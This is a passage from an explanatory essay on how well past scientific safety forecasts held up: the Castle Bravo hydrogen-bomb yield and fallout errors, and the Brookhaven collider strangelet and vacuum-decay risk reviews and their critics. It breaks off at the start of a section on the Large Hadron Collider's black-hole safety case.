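The minus sign means that this reaction absorbs energy, and a neutron with less than about 2.8 MeV cannot cause it. A slower neutron may stick to the lithium-7 and turn it into lithium-8, but that nucleus takes most of a second to decay, and the explosion is over in about a millionth of a second. Lithium-7 therefore adds nothing useful to the explosion when the neutrons are slow, so somebody might understandably expect little from it.

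The fusion of tritium and deuterium releases fast neutrons, with about 14 MeV of energy, which break up lithium-7 fairly often and produce tritium. The neutron survives the collision with less energy and can make a second tritium nucleus from lithium-6. When both tritium nuclei fuse with deuterium, they release two fast neutrons where there had been one. Lithium-7 therefore supplied extra fuel and increased the number of neutrons.

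The extra neutrons probably mattered more than the extra fusion, because a layer of uranium surrounded the bomb's fuel. Ordinary uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction, but it splits when a fast neutron hits it and releases about 200 MeV, more than ten times the energy of one fusion. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) attributes 10 of Bravo's 15 megatons to fission.

Johnson writes in *The Black Hole Case* that lithium-7 instead lost a neutron and became lithium-6, which then served as more fuel. That reaction does happen, but it needs neutrons above 8 MeV and is much rarer than the one that makes tritium directly.

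### What the designers had predicted

Most accounts put the expected yield at about 6 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) gives 5 to 6. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of these weapons, gives a best guess of 6 in a range of 4 to 8. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, gives 6 to 7. The laboratory's figure is the closest to an official one, although it comes from a short public notice written long afterwards. The test schedule of February 1954 listed 6.0 megatons, the bottom of the laboratory's range.

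The accounts differ much more over the largest yield that the designers thought possible. Wellerstein gives their maximum prediction as 6 megatons, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive gives it as 8. Kunkle and Ristvet call it a legend that the yield took everybody by surprise. They cite a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave the test's scientific leaders, Alvin Graves and William Ogle, a calculated upper limit as large as 15 megatons. The designers thought a substantially lower yield was most probable, but wrote that 15 megatons "should be allowed for in safety considerations".

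Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that issued their history, so neither was an outsider judging the test. But they rely on a dated message sent before the shot, which is better evidence than a range in a later summary. Wellerstein had only skimmed their history when he wrote his post.

The task force that ran the tests based its protection of people on the maximum possible yield, and its protection of buildings and equipment on the most probable yield. In December 1953 Ogle went further and told his staff to set the distances for aircraft using his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives. The explosion heavily damaged the buildings on Bikini, as one would expect if the planners had designed their protection for 6 megatons.

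### Did anybody overlook lithium-7?

The most common explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7 as inert. Johnson, following Ord and his co-authors, says the yield model left out lithium-7's reactions, and uses Bravo as an example of an incomplete model. Brookings says more cautiously that the scientists did not realise how much the fuel would contribute.

The discussion below Wellerstein's post includes two conflicting accounts of how the designers treated lithium-7. One reader quotes historian Lorna Arnold, who wrote in *Britain and the H-Bomb* that the designers had considered only the lithium-6, discovered their error, and sent a last-minute warning that reached the test staff too late. Wellerstein doubted that they had ignored lithium-7. He reasoned that they must have made at least preliminary calculations of how it would burn, because Los Alamos had planned well before Bravo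 to test a bomb that depended on it. As he understood it, they were unsure whether it would burn well and did not expect good results.

Wellerstein's argument is the stronger one. The planned bomb, Castle Romeo, used natural lithium, and more than nine-tenths of its lithium nuclei were lithium-7. Nobody could have forecast Romeo's yield without deciding what lithium-7 would do, so the designers are unlikely to have been unaware of the reaction or to have forgotten it. They probably either estimated its effect far too low or judged it too small to include. The reader who quoted Arnold guessed that they dismissed the reaction because they had noticed it absorbs energy, which is plausible but unproven.

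Nobody in that exchange produced the yield calculation, and the official figures do not show what it assumed. The message of 18 February does not settle what the calculation assumed either, because its upper limit of 15 megatons could simply be the yield somebody calculated for the case where nearly all the fuel burned. Arnold's late warning may be a garbled memory of that message, though no evidence connects the two.

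Whichever version is right, this was a model error. The designers' description of the bomb understated the role of lithium-7. The general theory of nuclear reactions was sound, and nobody has suggested that they made an arithmetic mistake.

### The other shots in the series

Bravo was one of six shots in Operation Castle, and the forecasts for the other five show how accurate the designers' methods were in general. The measured yields below come from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet on the series. The first forecasts come from the February 1954 schedule, and the second from a schedule revised after Bravo.

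| Shot (1954) | Lithium-6 in the fuel | First forecast (megatons) | Forecast after Bravo | Measured yield | Measured ÷ first forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, 1 March | 40% | 6 | – | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo, 27 March | 7.5% | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Koon, 7 April | 7.6% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Union, 26 April | 95% | 3 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 6.9 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Yankee, 5 May | 40% | none for this device | 9.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 (against the revised figure) |
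| Nectar, 14 May | mainly a fission device | 1.8 | 1 to 3 | 1.69 | 0.94 |

The February schedule had listed 8 megatons for Yankee, but that figure was for a different bomb, which used liquid deuterium. Bravo's success made that bomb obsolete. Graves and Ogle cancelled its test, although it was already assembled on site, because it might have been the most powerful American bomb ever tested and they saw too little reason to fire it.

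Only Nectar came close to its first forecast. Koon fell short, with about a ninth of its expected yield. Its designers, at the rival laboratory in Livermore, had allowed for a yield of 0.33 to 3.5 megatons, and the result was below that range. They later concluded that neutrons from the fission bomb had heated the fusion fuel too early.

Lithium-7, the usual explanation, does not fit the Union test well. Only 5 per cent of that bomb's lithium was lithium-7, so the isotope can have added little, yet the yield was about twice the first forecast. Either the designers were generally too cautious about how well solid fuel would burn, or something else in their model was also wrong. Lithium-7 probably accounts for much of the unexpected yield in Bravo and Romeo, but the series as a whole suggests that the designers made other errors too.

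Bravo also showed the designers that their forecasts were too low, but not by how much. The revised schedule doubled the forecast for Romeo to 8 megatons, and Romeo yielded 11. The schedule came out on 14 April, after Romeo and Koon had exploded, but its figures for both were still wrong, so they look like forecasts made before the tests and not corrections made afterward.

### Yield, wind and evacuation

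Fallout from Bravo began to land on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. Children on Rongelap played in the flakes, which looked like snow. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received excessive doses. Fallout also sickened all 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them later died. People remember the test as a disaster because of these injuries, which are easy to blame on the extra 9 megatons.

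Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have received fallout even at the design yield, and that the extra yield only made it worse, because the height and shape of a mushroom cloud do not depend strongly on the size of the explosion. They compare Bravo with Union, a 6.9-megaton test whose cloud rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles across after ten minutes. Bravo's cloud rose above 115,000 feet and was 75 miles across after ten minutes. They also point out that every Castle test at Bikini contaminated Rongelap.

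Their own figures show that this answer is incomplete. According to the aerial surveys, someone who stayed on Rongelap would have received about 180 roentgens from Bravo, 11 from Romeo and 3.4 from Union. (The roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure, and a few hundred of them within a day or two can kill.) The tests are not directly comparable, because the winds were different and Romeo and Union exploded on barges, so they threw up much less solid debris than Bravo, which exploded on a reef. Still, these doses do not show that a 6-megaton Bravo would have done similar harm. If fission had supplied the same share of the energy, such a bomb would have made about 40 per cent as much radioactive material. Forty per cent of 180 roentgens is 72, which is still above the 50 roentgens that the task force usually treated as significant fallout. The higher yield probably made the doses two or three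 times larger, but the test would have been dangerous without it.

The error that endangered the islanders was in the fallout forecast. Planners expected the cloud to carry most of the radioactive debris into the calm air of the stratosphere, where it would stay long enough to lose most of its radioactivity. The Ivy Mike test seemed to confirm this, because searchers could account for only about 5 per cent of its debris. But Wellerstein notes that the monitoring seems to have covered only the islands, and Mike's fallout had blown out over open sea.

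Since nobody had proved that debris stays in the stratosphere, the planners kept their requirement that the high winds blow away from inhabited islands. They also counted fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, included particles down to 70 micrometres across instead of 100, and widened the danger sector by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. The change in particle size alone doubled the danger area. But they applied all these margins to a column of debris 15 miles wide that stopped at the bottom of the stratosphere. In reality, coral from the reef went up into the stratosphere and came straight down again from a cloud about 100 miles wide, in grains as large as half a millimetre at Rongelap. Kunkle and Ristvet redraw the planners' danger area using a cloud of roughly the right width, and the new area includes both Rongelap and the neighbouring atoll of Rongerik.

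An easy check would not have caught the error. Months before the shot, Navy scientists scaled up the results of a small test in Nevada, and their estimate put the inhabited atolls far outside the hazardous area. Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer who worked on fallout, nevertheless wrote afterwards that simply scaling up those results would have shown the danger and stopped the shot.

The wind forecast was a much smaller part of the problem. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, told the press on 31 March that the wind had not followed the predictions. Graves and the task force commander, General Percy Clarkson, found that the forecast had been essentially correct. The important upper winds were off by about 10 degrees, in the wrong direction but within the normal error. The low winds blowing towards Rongelap, which critics often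 cite, carried debris only a short way before it sank into the trade winds and drifted back to Bikini.

The task force could have spared the islanders by moving them before the explosion. For Ivy Mike, it had put the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, on a ship beforehand. The policy for Castle was to make every effort to avoid evacuations, partly because Mike's measured fallout had been so small and partly because of budget cuts. Merril Eisenbud, who directed the Atomic Energy Commission's Health and Safety Laboratory, later recalled that the commission had recommended being ready to evacuate people and that the military had refused (quoted in Pierce 2024, *It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*, from documents at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington). Rongelap's people left on 3 March, two days after the explosion, and Brookings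 judges the evacuations too slow to prevent dangerous doses.

The extra yield increased the doses, and the wind error may have increased them slightly. People were exposed because they had been left on the islands, a decision based on a mistaken understanding of the cloud.

### One calculation right and one wrong

Toby Ord, the philosopher who led the work on flawed safety arguments, returned to these events in *The Precipice* (2020). He observes that the physicists correctly calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite but miscalculated lithium's part in a hydrogen bomb. He warns against concluding that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was as high as 50 per cent. He argues only that the physicists' record was not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on.

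Castle Bravo is evidence that leading experts can leave out an important process even when the stakes are high. The bomb's designers were among the best physicists in the United States, they had money and time, and some people in Washington believed that the future of the free world might depend on the test. The designers still misjudged a reaction in the bomb's main ingredient.

But the ignition calculation used pessimistic numbers to rule out ignition, while Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate. A best estimate can miss in either direction, as Koon shows. The nearest equivalent to the ignition calculation is the upper limit they sent on 18 February. The yield stayed below that limit, though apparently not by much. If Ord had paired the two upper limits, he would have counted two right and none wrong.

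The choice of Bravo also matters because people remember it for its failed forecast. Few people cite the forecast for Ivy Mike, which was 10 megatons with an outside chance of 50. The bomb yielded 10.4. Before Mike, scientists had also considered whether the explosion might cause a tsunami by setting off an underwater landslide, or cool the Earth by throwing dust into the sky. They judged a tsunami too unlikely to justify any major change to the test and found no appreciable chance of cooling, and neither happened. In 1953 a naval weather officer, Elbert Pate, suggested that a large bomb might seed a typhoon. Graves and others rejected the idea, and a study during Castle found no such effect.

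These successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a harmless outcome does not show that the reasoning behind the forecast was sound. They do show that the tally of "one right and one wrong" depends on which two calculations one picks. A longer list from the same programme would include more correct calculations, but nobody has compiled one in a way that would support an error rate.

The fallout forecast is better evidence for Ord's concern than the yield prediction, because it was meant to show that the islands would be safe. The forecasters knew their data were thin and added margins to allow for that, but their mistake was in an assumption about where the debris would be, which none of the margins covered. An earlier test that nobody had measured properly also supported that assumption. In 1946, Konopinski and his colleagues had been unable to rule out this kind of failure.

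## What errors were found in the Brookhaven collider reviews?

Two teams of physicists concluded in 1999 that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would not destroy the Earth. Critics found that both teams had claimed more than their evidence supported, and one team later withdrew part of its claim. None of the errors showed that the collider was dangerous.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) accelerates two beams of gold nuclei in opposite directions and collides them. Each proton or neutron in the beams carries 100 billion electronvolts (GeV), and the physicists planned about 200 billion collisions over ten years. They hoped to create a state of matter in which quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, move freely.

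In July 1999 *Scientific American* published a letter from a reader, W. L. Wagner, about the danger of black holes at Brookhaven. Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist, tried to reassure readers by replying that black holes were not a credible danger, but he also mentioned another disaster, which he called "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case*, his reply seems to have started the public controversy.

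Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek, to review the possible disasters. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay RHIC. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999) concluded that existing evidence, theory or both firmly excluded every scenario. Three theorists working at CERN reached a similar conclusion at about the same time.

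### The feared event

Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays into the other two. Two identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so compression forces up and down quarks into states of higher and higher energy. In very dense matter, some of them can lower their energy by turning into strange quarks. Physicists call the result strange matter, and it may exist in the cores of neutron stars.

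In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei even without high pressure. Ordinary nuclei would still last, because a nucleus could turn into strange matter only if many of its quarks became strange quarks at almost the same moment.

A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter, and its danger depends on its electric charge. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would make it neutral. Because strange quarks are heavier, a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them, which would make it positive. According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), ordinary nuclei would then repel it, which would inhibit fusion. It would gather electrons and behave like an unusual kind of atom.

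A negative strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, become positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then attract another nucleus. The CERN theorists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz calculated in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

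Kent, whose 2003 paper also examined Compton's three-in-a-million figure, lists five conditions for this disaster:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets with a negative charge can be stable too.
3. RHIC's collisions can produce negative strangelets that last long enough to do harm.
4. Such a strangelet survives the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material.
5. It then fuses with nuclei and makes ever larger negative strangelets, in a runaway reaction.

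Kent wrote that physicists generally find the arguments against the first three conditions convincing, but that the last two would be plausible if the first three held. Busza and his colleagues gave several reasons for doubting the first three. Searches had found no strange matter. Surface effects should make small lumps unstable, and only small lumps could come out of a collision. The collisions are also far too hot for a cold, dense object to condense easily. A negative strangelet is especially hard to make because it needs so many strange quarks. One with the mass of 20 protons and a charge of −1 would need 22 strange quarks, while one with the same mass and a charge of +4 would need 12.

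### The evidence from cosmic rays

Collisions of this kind already happen on the Moon, which has no atmosphere to stop cosmic rays, the fast nuclei that arrive from space. Busza and colleagues estimated that over about five billion years, iron nuclei from space had hit iron nuclei in the lunar surface about 10²⁸ times at energies above 10 GeV per proton or neutron. If RHIC's 200 billion collisions could be expected to make one dangerous strangelet, the collisions on the Moon should have made about 50,000 trillion, and the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

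The report gives the rate of these lunar collisions as 2 × 10¹³ a second, about 300 times the rate implied by its own total. Its formula gives 6 × 10¹⁰ a second, the figure in the revised version. The mistake had no effect because the total was right.

Dar and colleagues pointed out a more serious problem. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products fly on at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would hit other nuclei in the lunar soil and break up before it could stop. RHIC's beams have equal and opposite momentum, so a strangelet formed in the middle of a collision could be almost at rest. Dar and colleagues estimated that a strangelet moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light would have a fair chance of surviving an encounter with another nucleus.

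In the worst case, then, RHIC could make strangelets that survive when those on the Moon did not, so the Moon's existence would not be evidence that RHIC was safe. Earlier accelerator experiments would provide little evidence either. One at CERN had already recorded as many collisions between lead nuclei as RHIC would produce between gold nuclei in 100 years, but it used lower energy and a stationary target, so its products also moved fast.

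### Bounds from the Moon

Busza and his colleagues thought this worst case unreasonable. They expected strangelets to emerge mostly alongside the fragments of the colliding nuclei, in which case a few of those made on the Moon would be slow enough to survive. They estimated the surviving fraction at between one in a thousand and one in ten million, depending on the details, and used the lowest value.

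The reviewers also had to decide which lunar collisions resembled RHIC's. Iron is common in cosmic rays and lunar soil, but RHIC uses gold. They thought that collisions at the lower energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator were more likely to make strangelets, so they calculated several cases. Kent later worked out the risk bounds their results imply. If the Moon should have made 10,000 surviving strangelets for each one made at RHIC, and it made none, the expected number at RHIC can hardly be much above 1/10,000.

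| Collisions counted on the Moon | Surviving strangelets expected there for each one at RHIC | Bound implied in 1999 | Bound in the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 5 billion | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 50,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 0.1 | none | none |

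The bounds cover ten years of running. In the revised version of May 2000, the team allowed for strangelets breaking up at RHIC as well as on the Moon, which made each of the first three bounds ten times tighter. "Gold" stands for all the heaviest nuclei in cosmic rays, which are about 100,000 times rarer than iron. The last row is the closest to RHIC, but its bound gives no assurance of safety.

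### Bounds from the stars

Dar and his colleagues looked for natural collisions that would produce slow strangelets. Two cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space with nearly equal energies, as RHIC's beams do. These collisions are rare, but they have been happening throughout the galaxy for billions of years. Any slow strangelets they produced would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into a new star, which they would then convert into strange matter in an explosion like a supernova.

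Write p for the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. The calculation assumes that only heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy or above can make them. Over ten billion years, collisions in space would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ p strangelets in each cubic centimetre. A star like the Sun gathers its gas from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain 10¹⁶ p strangelets on average. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, which gives:

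stars destroyed per year = (2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ p) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ p

A galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years. Dar and his co-authors judged that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were increasing that number by half. That limits supernovae caused by strangelets to 2.5 × 10⁻³ a year per galaxy, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying by RHIC's 200 billion collisions gives an upper bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years.

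A strangelet might instead consume a star slowly, without an explosion. The converted stars would then add to the galaxy's light. The most pessimistic version of this calculation gives a bound of 2 in a million, which is 100 times weaker.

### Misreading the bounds

Dar and his colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, or for five million if stars burned slowly. Kent pointed out that both statements are wrong. If p were exactly at its limit of 10⁻¹⁹, RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet on average in 500 million years, and the chance of destroying the Earth by then would be about 63 per cent. The bound shows only that disaster would be unlikely early in such a run.

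Busza and his colleagues made a similar mistake. They called Dar's limit on p a factor of 10⁸ below "the value required for the safety of RHIC", but at that "required" value RHIC would be expected to make a dangerous strangelet during its ten years. They also wrote that the second and third rows of the table left "a comfortable margin of error", though those rows allowed a chance of destroying the Earth of up to 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 respectively. The body of the report cited a safety factor of 10¹⁷, which ignores strangelets breaking up in the lunar soil. The appendix allowed for this and gave a factor of 5 billion for the same case.

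In a note added in July 2015, Kent guessed how they had gone wrong. If RHIC were nearly certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the expected number of surviving strangelets made on the Moon would be 10,000, and the Moon's chance of lasting until now would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. The Moon's existence is therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster at RHIC, but a safety argument must also exclude small chances of disaster. If RHIC had a 1-in-10,000 chance of making such a strangelet, the expected number on the Moon would fall to one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, so its existence would not be surprising.

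By the same reasoning, the Moon's survival supports each lunar bound with 95 per cent confidence only if the bound is about three times weaker.

In his note, Kent also corrects an error of his own. After a query from Eric Johnson, the legal scholar who wrote *The Black Hole Case*, he found that he had doubled the team's most conservative bound in the published paper. The note also contains a new error. Kent argues that nobody could derive a bound tighter than e⁻¹ times the stated figure, and for the most conservative case, 1 in 100,000, he gives 1 in 36,788. The correct figure is about 1 in 272,000; he multiplied 100,000 by e⁻¹ instead of dividing by it. Neither error affects his argument.

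### The first team withdraws a claim

In the first version of their report, Busza and his colleagues wrote that cosmic-ray collisions gave "ample reassurance" about strangelets. After Kent's criticisms, they removed the reassuring descriptions and said they did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. They also conceded that, in a worst-case analysis, observations alone gave no fully satisfactory bound.

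Part of the reason was a loophole that Wagner and Kent had raised in correspondence. It involved a strangelet that lasts longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. At RHIC, such a strangelet would have time to stop in solid matter and start growing. In space, it would decay long before any star formed around it, so the supernova evidence would not rule it out. The Moon argument survives this objection, because a strangelet made in lunar soil would meet other nuclei at once. To escape both arguments, a strangelet would have to be short-lived and also form only at rest in the middle of a collision, or only between nuclei heavier than iron. Busza and his colleagues called the short lifetime highly contrived and the idea of forming only at rest bizarre.

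The team then relied on theory, which the first version had already claimed was enough on its own to exclude a disaster. It gave two estimates of how often a heavy-ion collision might produce a strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and a charge of +2. In one model, particles made in the collision stick together, and each extra proton or neutron makes the clump 50 times rarer, which gives one strangelet in 10⁴³ collisions. The other model treats the collision as a hot gas in equilibrium and gives one in 2 × 10²⁷. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand trillion, which shows how uncertain they are. But even at the higher rate, RHIC would be expected to produce only about 10⁻¹⁶ strangelets, and a negatively charged one would be harder to make.

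Kent accepted that relying on theory might be defensible, but he objected that the laboratory had publicised a different argument. He understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report. He knew of no effort to seek authorisation again, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the unrevised version.

### Assumptions the teams had not defended

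The revision did not answer all of Kent's objections. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had played devil's advocate, looking for ways the observational arguments might fail.

Kent found four weak points in the Moon argument. Iron might be a poor substitute for gold. The assumed distribution of strangelet speeds might have the wrong form. Even if the form was right, one of the distribution's parameters might lie outside the range the team tried. The formula for a strangelet's chance of surviving in lunar soil might also be wrong. The first point matters most, because the bounds disappear if only collisions between very heavy nuclei make dangerous strangelets. Kent showed that the lunar bounds could fail even without the extreme distribution of speeds that the team had said its worst case needed.

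Dar and his colleagues had called their supernova limit "fool-proof", but it depended on their estimate that strangelets slower than a tenth of the speed of light would survive. The limit is inversely proportional to the cube of that threshold speed, so if the true threshold were a hundredth of the speed of light, the limit would rise from 2 in 100 million to 2 in 100,000. The argument could also fail if strangelets were short-lived, or if they turned into something harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the most common element in space. It could fail, too, if the absorbed nuclei decayed in a way that gave the strangelet kicks, speeding it up until it broke apart.

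Kent also questioned the claim that a positive strangelet would be harmless. The Sun's gravity could overcome the electric repulsion, so a positive strangelet that reached the Sun might start a runaway reaction there. He thought the danger small, but noted that engineers sometimes reuse detector components in spacecraft. Of the Moon and supernova arguments, only the supernova argument covers positive strangelets, and it has the same weak points here.

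Kent's general objection was that observations cannot establish a bound without theoretical assumptions, and that nobody can claim a bound of 2 in 100 million without being at least that confident in those assumptions. The bound leaves out the flaw term, the risk that remains if one of the assumptions is wrong. Kent did not claim that any of them was false, and his objections did not affect the theoretical arguments.

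### Only survivors can look

After earlier criticism of the physics in the observational arguments, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) questioned the use of survival as evidence. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but this does not by itself show that natural catastrophes capable of ending it are very rare, because nobody could be present on a planet where one had already happened. Even if an average region of space suffered one every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves in a region that had escaped. According to *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), the same effect erases or distorts what people can learn from the record of past catastrophes on Earth.

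This most weakens the reviews' argument against vacuum decay, a third scenario that Busza and his colleagues considered. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its most stable state and that a violent enough collision might start a change to a lower state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Busza and his colleagues relied on a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees that about 10⁴⁷ cosmic-ray collisions of heavy nuclei had already occurred close enough in space and time to have affected us. But the evidence that none of those collisions triggered vacuum decay is that we are still here, and we could not have observed anything else.

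The supernova argument avoids the problem, because a distant star could explode without harming anybody on Earth. It is less clear whether the argument from the Moon's survival does. Dar and his co-authors estimated that conversion to strange matter would release several MeV for each proton or neutron. If the Moon converted quickly, the heat would sterilise the Earth, so people on Earth could only ever observe a Moon that had survived.

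Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the effect by using evidence from objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets of the solar system have not become black holes or lumps of strange matter, which we would know because we could still detect their gravity. Astronomers have also seen planets pass in front of other stars, and stars more than ten billion years old are common. This evidence does not cover vacuum decay, because nobody would see it before it arrived.

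Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth to limit how often vacuum decay could happen. If catastrophes often destroyed whole regions of space, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe had much time to happen. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. If τ is short, a planet that formed as late as the Earth is very unlikely. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind happen on average at most once every 1.1 billion years.

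To turn this into a bound for colliders, they used the Brookhaven review's claim that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. That makes the risk from accelerators at most one in a trillion a year, which they called reassuringly small.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the argument from the Earth's age contained a fundamental error. He pointed out that if catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms late has the same chance of surviving its next few billion years as one that forms early. The Earth's age would therefore be evidence about the rate only if catastrophes also prevented planets from forming, which strangelets, black holes and asteroids would not do.

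The objection holds for those cases but is weak for vacuum decay, which would destroy the gas from which a planet might later form. In the extended version of their paper, dated December 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to assess scenarios that the evidence from planets and stars doesn't cover, mainly vacuum decay. They also thanked Kent for spotting loopholes in an earlier version.

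Kent's second, stronger objection was that the factor of 1,000 depended on the Brookhaven team's preferred assumptions. Under the team's most conservative assumptions, he wrote, natural events outnumber those at accelerators only tenfold, so the bound would be one in ten billion a year. Tegmark and Bostrom had given no reason to think that the chance of the conservative assumptions being right was small compared with one in a trillion.

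### What the errors changed

The errors did not overturn the conclusion that RHIC was safe, but two of them changed the grounds for it. If strangelets could be short-lived and moved at the worst-case speed, evidence from the Moon and stars could not rule out a disaster without additional theoretical arguments. The survivor effect invalidated the simple argument against vacuum decay, which Tegmark and Bostrom replaced with a weaker one.

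The misdescribed bounds affected how much reassurance a reader should have taken from the observations. A chance of up to 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth is too high to be reassuring, however strong the theoretical case for safety. The wrong collision rate and Kent's two numerical slips made no important difference.

Kent cautioned that the theory and the observational bounds are not independent protections, because the bounds themselves use theoretical assumptions. If physicists were badly wrong about how strangelets behave, both arguments could fail together. A later search led by Sandweiss found no strangelet candidates, so it gave no sign of such an error.

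### How small a risk is small enough?

Kent also objected to what the reviews counted as safe, and this objection would hold even if every bound were correct. Dar's bound of 2 in 100 million, multiplied by a world population of 6 billion, allows 120 expected deaths. The most conservative lunar bound in the revised Brookhaven paper allows 60,000. Kent thought it clear that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. By the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as killing the expected number for certain. A risk is therefore negligible only if it is well below 1.6 in 10 billion, which corresponds to one expected death.

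Kent then compared the bounds with existing safety policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. The accidents it considered would typically kill about five people. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to 6 billion people gives an acceptable risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Dar's bound works out at 2 in a billion a year, about two million times higher. Kent also estimated that if humanity could otherwise survive as long as the Earth, its destruction would prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting those lives lowers the acceptable risk to 10⁻²² a year.

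The reviewers did not accept this approach. According to Kent, De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Busza and his colleagues declined to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN considered an "asteroid test", under which any risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion a year, would be acceptable. Kent answered that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one, and that asteroid impacts may be avoidable, since people could learn to deflect asteroids.

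De Rújula's objection holds only if the 120 deaths are taken as a forecast, and Kent did not take them that way. He stressed that a bound is not an estimate, and that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He asked whether people would go ahead if they knew that the risk equalled the bound, which is a fair way to judge a bound that scientists offer as sufficient reassurance on its own.

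The standard of 10⁻¹⁵ is harder to defend as a rule for all experiments. Kent conceded that it leaves out the benefits of research, such as discoveries that might save many lives. It would also be very hard to meet, because even if a safety argument had only a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, the yearly risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in a billion. Kent still expected that more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have made RHIC's bounds much tighter before the full experiment began.

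## How well does the Large Hadron Collider's safety case hold up?

CERN built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to collide protons at energies of up to 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV). Critics feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would grow until it consumed the Earth. The physicists' answer has three parts, each meant to hold if the one before it fails.

Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make a black hole, because gravity between single particles is far too weak. A collision there has about the same energy as two colliding mosquitoes (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008, in CERN's safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*). But some theorists have proposed that space has extra dimensions, curled up too small to notice. Gravity would then be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might produce as many as one black hole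 a second.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, describes how the safety argument changed with the theory. Physicists' 1999 statements about black holes proved substantially mistaken. In 2003, a CERN panel argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. The physicist William Unruh then questioned how well anyone understood evaporation, and in 2007, as the press and the public asked about safety, CERN set up a new group. According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN never presented this group as independent, and all five members were CERN theorists. However, the title page of the group's report lists one of them at an institute in Moscow.

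The group's conclusions about black holes rest on a long technical paper by Steven Giddings, of the University of California, and Michelangelo Mangano, of CERN. Mangano was also a member of the group, so its report is not an independent check on the paper.

### Black holes should decay

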